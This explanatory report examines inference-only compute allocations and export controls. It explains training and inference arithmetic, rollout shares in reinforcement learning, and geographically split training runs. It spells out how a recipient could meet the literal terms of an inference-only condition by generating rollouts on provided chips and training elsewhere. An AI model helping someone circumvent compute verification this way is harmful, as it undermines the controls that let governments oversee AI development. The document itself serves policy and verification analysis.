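# Reinforcement-learning rollouts and synthetic data generation on inference-only compute

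## What is an inference-only allocation, and how does training differ from inference?

An inference-only allocation is computing power that one party gives or rents to another on condition that the recipient uses it to run AI models and not to train them. The provider might be a state, a group of states or a cloud company. The recipient might be a country that wants AI for its hospitals and ministries but owns few of the specialized chips. Inference means running a finished model, while training is the process that made the model and could make a stronger one. The provider hopes to let the recipient use AI without giving it the means to build more powerful AI. Whether the condition can achieve that depends on what the chips do during training and inference.

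### What the chips do

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model often used as an example in this literature, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to specify any one of them. The model itself is a long list of numbers called weights or parameters. Llama has 405 billion of them, and at two bytes each they fill about 810 gigabytes.

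In a forward pass, the chips turn the input tokens into lists of numbers and multiply these by the weights, layer after layer. The result is a probability for each token in the vocabulary that it comes next. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass. A thousand-word answer takes well over a thousand passes, and none of them changes the weights.

Training starts with the same forward pass, but on text whose next token is already known. The trainer, meaning the machines that compute weight changes, measures how little probability the model gave to the right token and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. Then comes the backward pass. It works from the loss back through the layers and calculates, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. That quantity is the weight's gradient. An optimizer then nudges each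 weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta g$$

where $w$ is the weight, $g$ its gradient and $\eta$ a small step size. Practical optimizers replace the raw $g$ with running averages of past gradients, which they have to store for every weight. Those stored averages are the optimizer state. The trainer repeats the cycle on batch after batch of text. For Llama, by the figures that Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, take from Meta's paper, one step covered about 16 million tokens and took 6.2 seconds.

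### Two rules of thumb

A forward pass takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations per token and a training step takes about $6N$, where $N$ is the number of active parameters. All parameters are active in a dense model like Llama, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

*TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, derives these operation counts from a single layer with $n$ weights. In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of $2n$ operations. The backward pass calculates how the loss depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to compute the gradients of earlier layers. Each of these calculations also takes $2n$ operations, so the two passes together take $6n$. *sGPO* (2026) and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*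 (2026) apply the same counts to reinforcement learning, with $2N$ per token for generating a sample and $6N$ per token for learning from it.

Generating a token with Llama takes roughly 0.8 trillion operations, and training on it takes roughly 2.4 trillion. A 10,000-token piece of reasoning therefore takes about $8 \times 10^{15}$ operations to generate. One Nvidia H100 chip could do this in eight seconds at its theoretical peak, but real workloads run well below that peak and take longer.

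The rules are rough in two ways that matter for long reasoning. They leave out the cost of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a fuller forward cost per token:

$$2N + 2\,n_{\text{layers}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d_{\text{model}} + 2\,n_{\text{vocab}}\,d_{\text{model}}$$

Here $n_{\text{ctx}}$ is the length of the text in tokens, $d_{\text{model}}$ is the width of the model's internal vectors and $n_{\text{vocab}}$ is the size of the vocabulary. For Llama, with 126 layers and a width of 16,384, the middle term adds about 4 percent at 8,192 tokens and about two thirds at 131,072 tokens.

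The rules also count operations rather than time. The chips can read a whole prompt in one forward pass, but, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains, they have to write an answer one pass after another. In the figures that Scher and Thiergart use, 16 chips running Llama read about 5,000 tokens per second and wrote about 1,000. Training processes text in bulk, much as reading does, so the three-to-one ratio between learning from a token and generating it understates generation's share of chip time.

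### Why training needs more memory and far more traffic

To run a model, the chips must hold its weights and some working memory for the conversations in progress. To train it, they must also hold a gradient and the optimizer state for every weight, and they must keep each layer's intermediate results (its activations) until the backward pass has used them. One widely used recipe uses 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimizer state, which includes a more precise copy of the weight. With this recipe, Llama needs about 6.5 terabytes before activations, compared with 0.8 terabytes for the weights alone. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 81 chips to hold the training data structures before activations and 11 to hold just the weights.

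The gap in network traffic is much larger. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on the subject, describes communication as a central part of training, since chips must exchange parameters, gradients, optimizer states and activations. Inference involves some of this communication too, because a large model does not fit on one chip and the chips that jointly hold a copy must constantly exchange data. Training differs from inference in the traffic between copies.

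Meta did most of Llama's pretraining with many copies of the model at once, each on a group of 128 H100s. Each group processed its own share of the batch, and then the groups averaged their gradients to keep the copies' weights the same. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, with one two-byte gradient per weight, each group had to send about 810 gigabytes and receive the same amount every 6.2 seconds, which is 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. A group of the same size that only runs the model doesn't need to exchange data with the other groups. It takes in prompts and sends out answers, and even if it reads at full speed, that comes to about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less than the training traffic in each direction.

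Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this by linking two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each and measuring the traffic between them. Training averaged about 1 gigabyte per second and inference about 10 kilobytes per second, a factor of 100,000. Their prototype had only four older chips, far fewer than a data center, and they acknowledge that it lacks realism. But the way companies build training clusters is consistent with their result. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a cluster in which every server has eight 400-gigabit network links, and attributes the need for this bandwidth to the gradients that servers must exchange during pretraining.

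All of this applies to conventional training. Researchers have found ways to synchronize model copies less often and to compress the data they exchange. Scher and Thiergart guess that combining these methods could cut traffic 10,000-fold, though they call this adjustment rough and a large source of error. Training would still require about 150 times as much traffic as inference.

### The stages of training

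Developers train a model in stages.

**Pretraining** gives the model its general knowledge by training it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it traditionally written by people.

**Supervised fine-tuning** continues training on a much smaller set of prompts and good answers, so that the model learns to respond as the examples do. It takes the same amount of arithmetic per token as pretraining, $6N$ operations.

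In **reinforcement learning**, the model attempts tasks. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and a checker (a program, a test or another model) scores it. The trainer then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

**Distillation** trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, usually a stronger one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes training the student to match the teacher's probabilities from training it on text the teacher wrote. Such text is one kind of synthetic data, which is training data that a model writes.

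These stages use inference very differently. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which pretraining uses sequences that the developers prepared in advance. Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation both rely on rollout workers, machines that generate attempts while others do the learning. In on-policy distillation, the student model generates text and the teacher model supplies its own probabilities for that text. Neither method can take a training step until a machine has run the model and produced text.

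### Who wants to separate inference from training, and why

The motive for an inference-only allocation is clearest in plans for an international agreement. A country behind in AI has little reason to give up training large models unless it gets something in return. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such plans, lists sharing AI resources among the possible inducements for states not at the forefront.

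Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a similar inducement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty prohibits training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Existing models would keep running, and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses would help persuade countries to join. Monitors would first determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues assume that existing models are safe enough to run, but accept that the controls would also have to cover inference if a model could cause catastrophe through inference alone or do much of the work of AI development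 itself.

Others are interested in the distinction because of trade. US export controls on high-end chips apply to whole countries, so they block harmless uses along with military ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that if inspectors could verify how buyers use exported chips, American companies might sell more of them without undermining the security aims of the controls.

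The US government has drawn a line at training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, warned in May 2025 that exporters may need a license if they know that a data center will use advanced chips to train models for companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries, and that the models will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A footnote in BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes training as feeding a model large quantities of data while optimization algorithms improve its performance, but does not mention producing the data. A newer rule, in force since November 19, 2026, has a different trigger. It applies to data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies based in those countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final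 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Engineers have been looking for ways to check whether chips are being used for training or only for inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the idea of limiting the links between chips to a 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues, who proposed small sets of chips that are tightly wired to each other and hard to connect to any others. In the summer of 2026, after AI company employees had asked the US government to back tools for pacing AI development, a hardware firm published Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Its first example of a claim the two countries might want to prove to each other is "This compute is only being used for inference and not training."

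### The rule and the result

If a recipient could prove that it had run only inference, the provider would know that nobody had computed gradients on its chips. It still wouldn't know whether the recipient was building a more capable model, which is what it wanted to find out. Baker and colleagues make the general point that inspectors may be able to confirm that a party has followed a technical rule, but someone still has to show that the rule serves the policy.

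The gap was smaller when nearly all the computing behind a model went into pretraining on human text. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, a commentary on US chip policy, argues that the export controls grew out of that period and that inference has since become central to progress. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, describes reinforcement learning as a way to turn computing power into high-quality synthetic data. If a model writes ten equally long answers to a problem and the trainer uses only the best one, the two rules of thumb imply that each token used in training takes $20N$ operations to generate and $6N$ to learn from. More than three quarters of the work is forward passes, which an inference-only condition permits.

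Scher and Thiergart, who helped propose the distinction, warned in 2024 that the cost of training might one day consist mostly of inference to create synthetic data, and that limits on the links between chips would not prevent this. The 2025 draft treaty lists innovations that make much better use of inference as a major risk to the agreement, partly because they might come with little warning. Its definition of a training run covers any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning. That definition could be read to include the machines that generate the rollouts, or to exclude them because they don't optimize any parameters themselves.

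A recipient could therefore comply with the literal terms of an inference-only condition by never computing a gradient on the provider's chips. It would save the text its models generate on those chips, copy it to a smaller cluster of its own, and compute the gradients there.

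## How much of a reasoning model's training is generating samples?

A recipient that generates its samples on the provider's chips still has to do the learning somewhere else. How much work that leaves depends on how much of reinforcement learning is generating attempts and how much is learning from them. Reinforcement learning is the method behind today's reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Estimates of generation's share run from a quarter to over nine tenths. Much of the spread comes from whether people count arithmetic operations, running time or numbers of chips, and a single training run can produce the whole range depending on the measure.

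### One step of GRPO

Most open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are trained with some variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), according to *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, an analysis by Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) that includes their own training experiments. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used GRPO for its R1 reasoning model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company used GRPO again to train separate experts in fields such as mathematics and coding, then merged them into one model.

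A training step begins with a batch of problems. In *APRIL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) used 32 problems per batch and had the current model attempt each one eight times, giving 256 rollouts of up to 16,384 tokens each. The attempts differ because the software picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A checker then scores every rollout, in the simplest case with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

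Next, the trainer compares each rollout with the others for the same problem. The rollout's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is its score, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58.

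An older method, proximal policy optimization, estimates advantages with a second trained model, the critic. GRPO has no critic, but it needs several attempts at every problem. Chen and colleagues put the usual group size at 8 or 16, and mention 64 for the hard task of writing low-level code for AI chips. In some groups, all the attempts get the same score. Every advantage is then zero and the model learns nothing from the group, although it took just as much compute to generate.

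Finally, the trainer runs forward and backward passes over the rollouts and updates the weights. In simplified form, the loss for one rollout is

$$-A_i \log p(y_i)$$

where $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the text $y_i$ that it wrote. Lowering this loss makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Practical versions also limit how much a rollout can push the weights once the model has moved away from the version that wrote it. The trainer then sends the new weights to the rollout workers, which start on the next batch.

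### Counting operations

As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes $2N$ operations and training on it takes $6N$. If the trainer uses every rollout once, generation accounts for a quarter of the $8N$ total per token. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the same accounting for its reinforcement-learning runs.

Discarding rollouts raises generation's share. If the trainer learns from a fraction $f$ of the generated tokens, the share is

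$$\frac{2N}{2N + 6Nf} = \frac{1}{1 + 3f}$$

If a trainer keeps one rollout in four, generation accounts for 57 percent of the operations. The share can also fall below a quarter, because some trainers go over the same rollouts more than once. With two passes over every rollout, it is 14 percent.

Chen and colleagues' runs suggest that keeping one rollout in four is fairly selective. When they trained GLM-5, an open-weight model, on coding tasks, all of its attempts succeeded on 55 percent of the problems, so it learned nothing from those attempts. If they were about as long as the others, generation took at least 43 percent of the useful operations. In another run, the system discarded 60 percent of the rollouts it started. Generation would have taken 45 percent if all of those had been complete, but the system cut many of them short, so the true figure is lower.

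Operation counts are a poor guide to chip time because chips rarely run at their peak speed. Suppose generation achieves 10 percent of peak speed and training achieves 40 percent. Dividing the operations by these utilization rates gives $20N$ for generation and $15N$ for training, so generation takes 57 percent of the chip time when the trainer uses every rollout. When the trainer keeps one rollout in four, generation takes 84 percent.

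Generation's share of chip time depends on the ratio between the two rates, which varies a great deal. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, the trainer reached only 10.5 percent of its peak. If generation ran at 10 percent in that case, its share of chip time would drop back to about a quarter.

### Why generation uses chips poorly

The chips must read every active weight from memory to generate each token of a rollout, and they use each weight for only two operations. At two bytes per weight, that is one operation per byte. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so generating one rollout at a time would leave more than 99 percent of its arithmetic capacity idle.

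Rollout workers generate many rollouts at once so that they can use each weight they read for all of them, but memory limits how many they can run. Each rollout needs its own store of intermediate results for the text so far (the KV cache), which grows with every token and which the chips must reread to generate the next one. Longer reasoning therefore means fewer rollouts at once and more data to read per token. The trainer processes text in bulk, so it can run thousands of tokens through the model each time it reads the weights.

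*SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its memory, as the main constraint on generating rollouts. Memory bandwidth was also part of the reason Meta gave generation its own chips in the system that *LlamaRL* (2025) describes. Meta's engineers then stored each of the rollout workers' weights in one byte and ran each copy of the 405-billion-parameter Llama on 8 chips instead of 16. With more rollouts in progress at once, the time for a training step fell from 100.5 to 59.5 seconds.

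Uneven rollout lengths make generation less efficient. Zhou and colleagues found that more than half of the rollouts on mathematics problems ended within a few thousand tokens, while a few ran nearly to the limit of 32,768. If the trainer waits for the whole batch, most of the rollout workers finish early and sit idle. The last few rollouts also use the chips least efficiently, because each read of the weights serves so few of them.

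APRIL reduces the time chips spend waiting for the slowest rollouts. It starts twice as many rollouts as the trainer needs, pauses the unfinished ones once enough have finished, and resumes them in the next step. This raised the output of the rollout workers by 8 to 44 percent, depending on the model, the data and the version of the algorithm. So a good part of recorded generation time can be idle time.

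Tasks for agents, which use tools and work through many turns, add other delays. Each rollout in Chen and colleagues' coding runs needed at least one sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running the model's code. One straggler took 7,500 seconds, and some sandboxes took an hour to start after the experimenters exceeded their account's limits. Patel and AJ (2025) point out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that most such environments run on ordinary processors. This waiting therefore lengthens a rollout without adding operations on the AI chips. Agents also give the chips more work. During the GLM-5 run, the number of tool calls rose from 20 to 51, and the model had to read increasingly long histories of its own actions.

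Scoring can require inference too. A short program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not the quality of a research report. *Thomson* (2026), a report on building a model for research and legal work, describes using other language models as judges for most of its rewards. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trained a small model to suggest useful concepts to a model four times its size, which wrote the answers and was not itself trained. Each step took about 413 seconds: 18 for the small model to generate its suggestions, 300 for the larger model to write answers, 85 for a model to judge them and 10, or about 2 percent of the step, to update the small model's weights. This set-up was unusual, but it shows that scoring can add substantially to the time spent on inference, since a judge needs no gradients.

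### Measured running time

APRIL prominently gives the figure of over 90 percent of running time, but Zhou and colleagues took it from an earlier paper on OpenRLHF, a training system. Their own tests measured how fast rollouts were generated, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mathematics problems and eight AMD MI300 or Nvidia H100 chips. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, then cite APRIL as one of two sources for a share of over 90 percent in work with long outputs. The figure may well be right for some runs, but its repetition across papers should not count as several independent measurements.

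Other figures in that survey are about 70 and 85 percent. *SortedRL* reports that rollouts can take 70 percent of computing resources with a 16,000-token limit. It also reports that a typical round of generation takes 15 to 20 minutes for a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

Gholipour and colleagues also ran their own test and got lower numbers. They trained Qwen3-32B on 16 Huawei Ascend 910B chips and timed the first 60 steps. They matched the prompt and answer lengths to real traffic on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the answers were short for a reasoning model. Generation took 49 percent of the time, and 58 percent when they lengthened the answers. They describe the test as a small-scale illustration, but it suggests that differences in rollout length explain much of the disagreement between published shares.

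The fullest public accounts are for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the chip time and energy for each stage of training. During reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 32B Think, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, rollouts averaged over 10,000 tokens. The rollout workers used 68,500 H100-hours and the trainer used 27,400, so generation took 71 percent of the chip time in that stage.

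The other measures give different answers for the same run:

- The trainer's chips spent about 75 percent of their time waiting for rollouts. Leaving out those idle hours, generation's share rises to about 91 percent.
- Generation used 88 percent of the energy, since waiting chips draw much less power.
- In operations, generation's share could have been as low as a quarter. The trainer processed 18.7 billion tokens, and the share was higher to the extent that the workers wrote rollouts that it never used.

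These figures imply that, over the whole run, the trainer did useful arithmetic at about 4 percent of its chips' peak speed, and the rollout workers did so at about 0.5 percent, counting only the tokens that the trainer used. Both rates are far below the 40 and 10 percent assumed in the worked example, and the ratio between them is larger, at about seven to one instead of four to one.

### Numbers of chips

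Many newer systems generate samples and train on them at the same time, using separate chips, so the training samples are slightly outdated. Engineers have to decide how many chips to assign to each task.

| Model and task | Chips | Share generating | Time the trainer waited | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, mathematics | 1,024 H100 | 50% | not reported | *LlamaRL* |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, tasks with checkable answers | H100 | 71% (of chip-hours) | about 75% | Morrison and colleagues |
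| Qwen3-235B Thinking, coding agent | 256 H200 | 75% | 30% | Chen and colleagues |
| GLM-5, coding agent | 256 H200 | 50% | 74% | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, coding agent, different software | 96 H200 | 67% | 60% | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, coding agent | 56, later 72 GB300 | 43%, later 33% | 30–60% | Chen and colleagues |

The number of chips is the least reliable of the three measures, because developers may have divided the chips badly between generation and training. In every run with a reported waiting time, the trainer had to wait for rollouts, so these splits probably understate how much generation was needed. Even within the Olmo 3 family, generation's share of chip-hours in reinforcement learning ranges from 50 percent for the small reasoning model to 88 percent for the small instruction-following model.

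Training needs extra memory, so a large model requires a sizable trainer even if that trainer spends most of its time waiting. Adding rollout workers doesn't fully solve the problem, as Morrison and colleagues note, because a few very long rollouts can still hold up the rest.

### Reinforcement learning beside pretraining

These shares are all of reinforcement learning alone, which may be a small part of a model's training. In June 2025, Patel and AJ wrote that AI labs generally spent little on reinforcement learning, especially compared with pretraining. No leading lab appears to have published the split for a 2026 model, so outsiders can judge the direction of change better than its size.

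The share of training spent generating samples appears to be growing. Chen and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that reinforcement learning now scales as pretraining once did, with performance rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Each equal gain therefore requires multiplying the training time, which gives labs a reason to keep spending more. DeepSeek's newer recipe requires a separate round of reinforcement learning for each field. Morrison and colleagues expect the share to keep growing as models reason for longer and use more tools.

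*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* examines how best to split a fixed budget. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 percent for one with 680 million. Llama 3.1 405B is about 600 times larger than the largest of these models, so extrapolating the trend to that size would be risky.

Actual numbers are available for Olmo 3, though it is well below the frontier. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version took 1.05 million H100-hours, and the reinforcement learning for its reasoning variant took 95,900, or about 9 percent as much. Generating rollouts took only 6 percent of all the chip time in the final runs that produced the model.

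Final runs, however, use a minority of the computing that goes into a model. Morrison and colleagues found that 82 percent of Olmo 3's H100-hours went into experiments, failed runs and other development work. They cite an estimate by Denain and Wu of the research group Epoch AI that final runs account for 10 to 23 percent of research computing at three major AI companies. Across the whole Olmo 3 project, reinforcement learning took 17 percent of the H100-hours and generating rollouts took 11 percent.

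Even that leaves out a large amount of inference. The institute spent another 4.9 million chip-hours on Frontier, a US supercomputer with AMD chips, to write synthetic data for later training stages and remove problems that were already too easy for the model. Hours on those chips aren't comparable with H100-hours, but the work caused about a sixth of the project's carbon emissions from running its computers. Patel and AJ describe similar work behind Alibaba's Qwen3. One stage of its reinforcement learning used fewer than 4,000 problems, and they argue that finding suitable ones takes extensive filtering and repeated inference.

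Generating samples takes a much larger share of the compute for a developer that starts from a model someone else has pretrained, as Thomson's developers did. The institute trained Olmo 3 32B Think from a base that it also used for the instruction-following version. Everything after that base took 96,561 H100-hours, and 71 percent of them went into generating rollouts.

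## Can samples be generated in one country and the model trained in another?

Yes, and at least one company has already done it. The coding company Cursor trained Composer 2, which has about a trillion parameters, on a single cluster while clusters in the United States and Europe generated rollouts for it. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the company did this because very large single clusters are hard to find on the market. Cursor couldn't spread the training around the world, so it spread the inference over smaller clusters instead. A recipient of an inference-only allocation would want a similar arrangement, generating rollouts on the provider's chips and training the model at home.

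### How a split run works

A split run follows the usual reinforcement-learning loop, but the rollouts and the new weights travel over a long-distance link. The workers send each rollout with its score and the probability the model gave to each token it picked. The trainer can use these probabilities to correct for differences between its version of the model and the workers' version.

In the simplest version, the workers and the trainer wait for each other. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, the company that ran the rollouts for Composer 2, says in the same interview that this leaves half the capacity idle. Distance makes the waits longer. Most split systems are therefore asynchronous. The workers keep generating with the last weights they received, and the trainer keeps learning from whatever samples have arrived. These samples are stale, meaning that they come from an older version of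 the model. If a worker starts a rollout with version 10 and the trainer has reached version 12 by the time it learns from that rollout, the rollout is two updates stale.

Some staleness arises even when all the machines are in one building. Dong, Goel and Yu (2026), in *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*, derive a formula for its average when the trainer is faster than the workers:

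$$\text{staleness} \approx \frac{C M}{B} + \rho$$

$C$ is the number of rollouts in progress and $B$ is the number that the trainer uses for each update. $M$ is the length of the longest attempt at a task divided by the average length. It matters because GRPO can't compare a group of attempts until the last one finishes. $\rho$ is the workers' speed as a fraction of the trainer's. In one run with 120 rollouts in progress, batches of 240, an $M$ of 1.42 and a $\rho$ of 0.63, the formula predicts a staleness of 1.34, and Dong and colleagues measured 1.26. Across six such runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, they measured staleness between 1.3 and 3.6.

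The formula assumes that new weights reach the workers almost instantly, but delivery over a long-distance link takes longer. A delivery that takes as long as one training step adds roughly one update of staleness, so the effect of distance depends on how delivery time compares with step length.

### Correcting for an older model's samples

The standard correction is importance weighting. In the form that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *GEPO*, use for split training, the trainer tries to maximize

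$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k}\left[\frac{\pi_{k+\tau}(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)}\, A(x,y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is the rollout and $A$ is its advantage. $\pi_k$ is the version of the model that generated the rollout, $\pi_{k+\tau}$ is the trainer's current version, and $\tau$ is the staleness. The fraction is the importance weight. If the old version gives an answer a probability of 10 percent and the current one gives it 20 percent, the old version generates that answer half as often, so the trainer gives each copy a weight of 2. With enough samples, the weighted average matches what fresh samples would have given.

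Importance weighting can require a very large number of rollouts. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences between the old and current models compound. If the current model gives every token of a 10,000-token rollout 0.1 percent more probability than the old one did, the importance weight is about 22,000, and that rollout outweighs the rest of the batch. GRPO avoids this by weighting each token separately and clipping weights that are too far from 1. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a clipped token contributes no gradient, so the model learns nothing from it.

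Their own method, GEPO, changes the denominator. With $p$ for the current model's probability and $q$ for the old one's, the weight for a rollout $y$ becomes

$$w(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\sum_i q(y_i)^2 \,/\, \sum_i q(y_i)}$$

where the sums run over all the attempts at the same task. The denominator is an average of the old model's probabilities that leans toward the likelier attempts, so one very unlikely attempt can't make its own weight explode. The correction is no longer exact on average, but it is much less erratic once the two versions have drifted far apart. When they are close, it can be slightly more erratic than the standard one.

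Besides staleness, rounding also causes errors in these weights. Computers round after every addition, and the trainer and the workers run different software, so they can compute slightly different probabilities from the same model and text. Mixture-of-experts models amplify the difference, because a tiny change can send a token to a different expert, or part of the network. For Composer 2, the workers sent back a record of which experts they had used for each token, and the trainer used the same ones.

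### How much data has to travel

A model with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each fills 200 gigabytes. Sending it takes 160 seconds at 10 gigabits per second, and 27 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. Composer 2's training steps took between 5 and 15 minutes. With steps of that length, the faster link could deliver each update before the next one was ready, but over the slower link the workers generating samples would fall two to five updates further behind.

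But most of the weights in the new copy are the same as in the old one. In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared the weights before and after single steps of reinforcement learning. About 1 percent had changed in the Qwen3 models they trained, 1.9 percent in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 2.6 percent in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Their system sends only the changed weights and the gaps between their positions, and each gap usually fits in one byte. For Qwen3-8B, this cut the update from 15.6 gigabytes to 202 megabytes, or about 1.3 percent.

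At the same ratio, the update for the 100-billion-parameter model is 2.6 gigabytes:

| What the trainer sends | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 200 GB | 160 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Only the changed weights | 2.6 GB | 2 seconds | 21 seconds |

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain why so few weights change. The trainer keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight, but the workers use a less precise 16-bit copy. In the usual 16-bit format, a weight changes only if the update exceeds about 1/256 of its size. A typical weight is about 0.019, so the threshold is about 0.00007. Reinforcement learning moves a weight by only about 0.000003 per step, because larger steps make training unstable. It would therefore take about 25 steps in the same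 direction to change the 16-bit copy. The small changes accumulate in the trainer's copy and are sent to the workers once they are large enough to change the 16-bit copy.

Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of weights stayed the same at each step in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. More than 98 percent were still unchanged after eight steps, so a worker that has missed several updates can catch up with little data. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 50 seconds between updates, they calculate that sending only the changed weights would require a link of about 0.2 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 90 percent of the time, compared with 20 for full copies. When they tried the method over the public internet, it cut the data sent by a factor of more than 100. The workers end up with exactly the same 16-bit weights as they would from a full copy, so the compression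 does not reduce quality.

The gradients can't be compressed in the same way, because nearly all of them are non-zero at every step. A run is therefore easier to split between the trainer and the workers than within the trainer. Miahi and Belilovsky did split the trainer, by having several trainers work separately for eight steps at a time and then exchange compressed summaries of their changes. For the 7-billion-parameter example, this needs about 2.6 gigabits per second, 13 times as much as supplying the workers.

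In the other direction, the text takes up little space. If the workers return 1,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, with four bytes for every token and four for its probability, the batch is 80 megabytes, about a thirtieth of the 2.6-gigabyte weight update. The record of which experts the model used for each token can be much bigger than the text. Dzhulgakov describes a model that picks 8 of 384 experts for each token at every layer. With 60 such layers, the record takes about 540 bytes per token before compression, or 5.4 gigabytes for the batch. Sending that at 10 gigabits per second takes about four seconds.

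All this is far less traffic than conventional training requires. Extrapolating from Miahi and Belilovsky's results, Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) estimates that an update to Llama 3.1 405B would be about 6 gigabytes instead of 810. With one update every five minutes, that averages 20 megabytes per second for each receiving site. During Llama's pretraining, each group of chips had to send 131 gigabytes per second, over 6,000 times as much, so a bandwidth limit that rules out pretraining could still allow this kind of training.

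### Tests over real and imitated distance

In 2025, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, on machines volunteered by outside contributors. Developers of later systems compare their results with this early demonstration. Prime Intellect sent full copies of the weights to the workers, and Miahi and Belilovsky report that each 62-gigabyte copy took an average of 14 minutes to arrive, which implies about 0.6 gigabits per second.

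Ruan and colleagues ran AuroraRL between a trainer in the United States and workers in Canada, over an ordinary link that varied between 0.5 and 1 gigabit per second. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The largest used six H100s for training and twelve older A100s for rollouts. Five steps with the 8-billion-parameter model took 5 minutes 9 seconds, compared with 15 minutes 48 seconds when the system sent full copies of the model. Throughput was 1 to 9 percent below their estimate for a single data center, which they calculated by taking the timings from their own runs and substituting the transfer time of a fast internal network.

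They also spread four workers over Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland. Throughput was 14 percent lower than with all four in Canada. With full copies it fell by 83 percent, because every worker had to wait for the slowest link. In another test, Google's cloud took back one of four rented workers mid-run, and the system gave its tasks to the other three, which kept running. This matters for a recipient because its access to remote chips might be intermittent.

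In *ECHO-2*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained on data-center A100s, which they priced at $3.06 an hour, and generated rollouts on remote RTX 5090 gaming cards, which they priced at $0.35. For Qwen3-8B, this cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by 33 to 36 percent compared with using only A100s. For a 32-billion-parameter model, they compared 76 gaming cards with 10 H100s on an ideal local network and saved only 4.6 percent. They capped the connections to imitate long-distance links, in some tests at 100 megabits per second for each worker.

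ECHO-2 sends full copies, and at that speed an 8-billion-parameter model takes at least 21 minutes to arrive. Workers pass pieces of the new weights along to one another so that the trainer's own connection doesn't become the bottleneck. Song and colleagues also give a rule for how many workers the trainer then needs:

$$\kappa T \ge D + \frac{\kappa R}{\mu}$$

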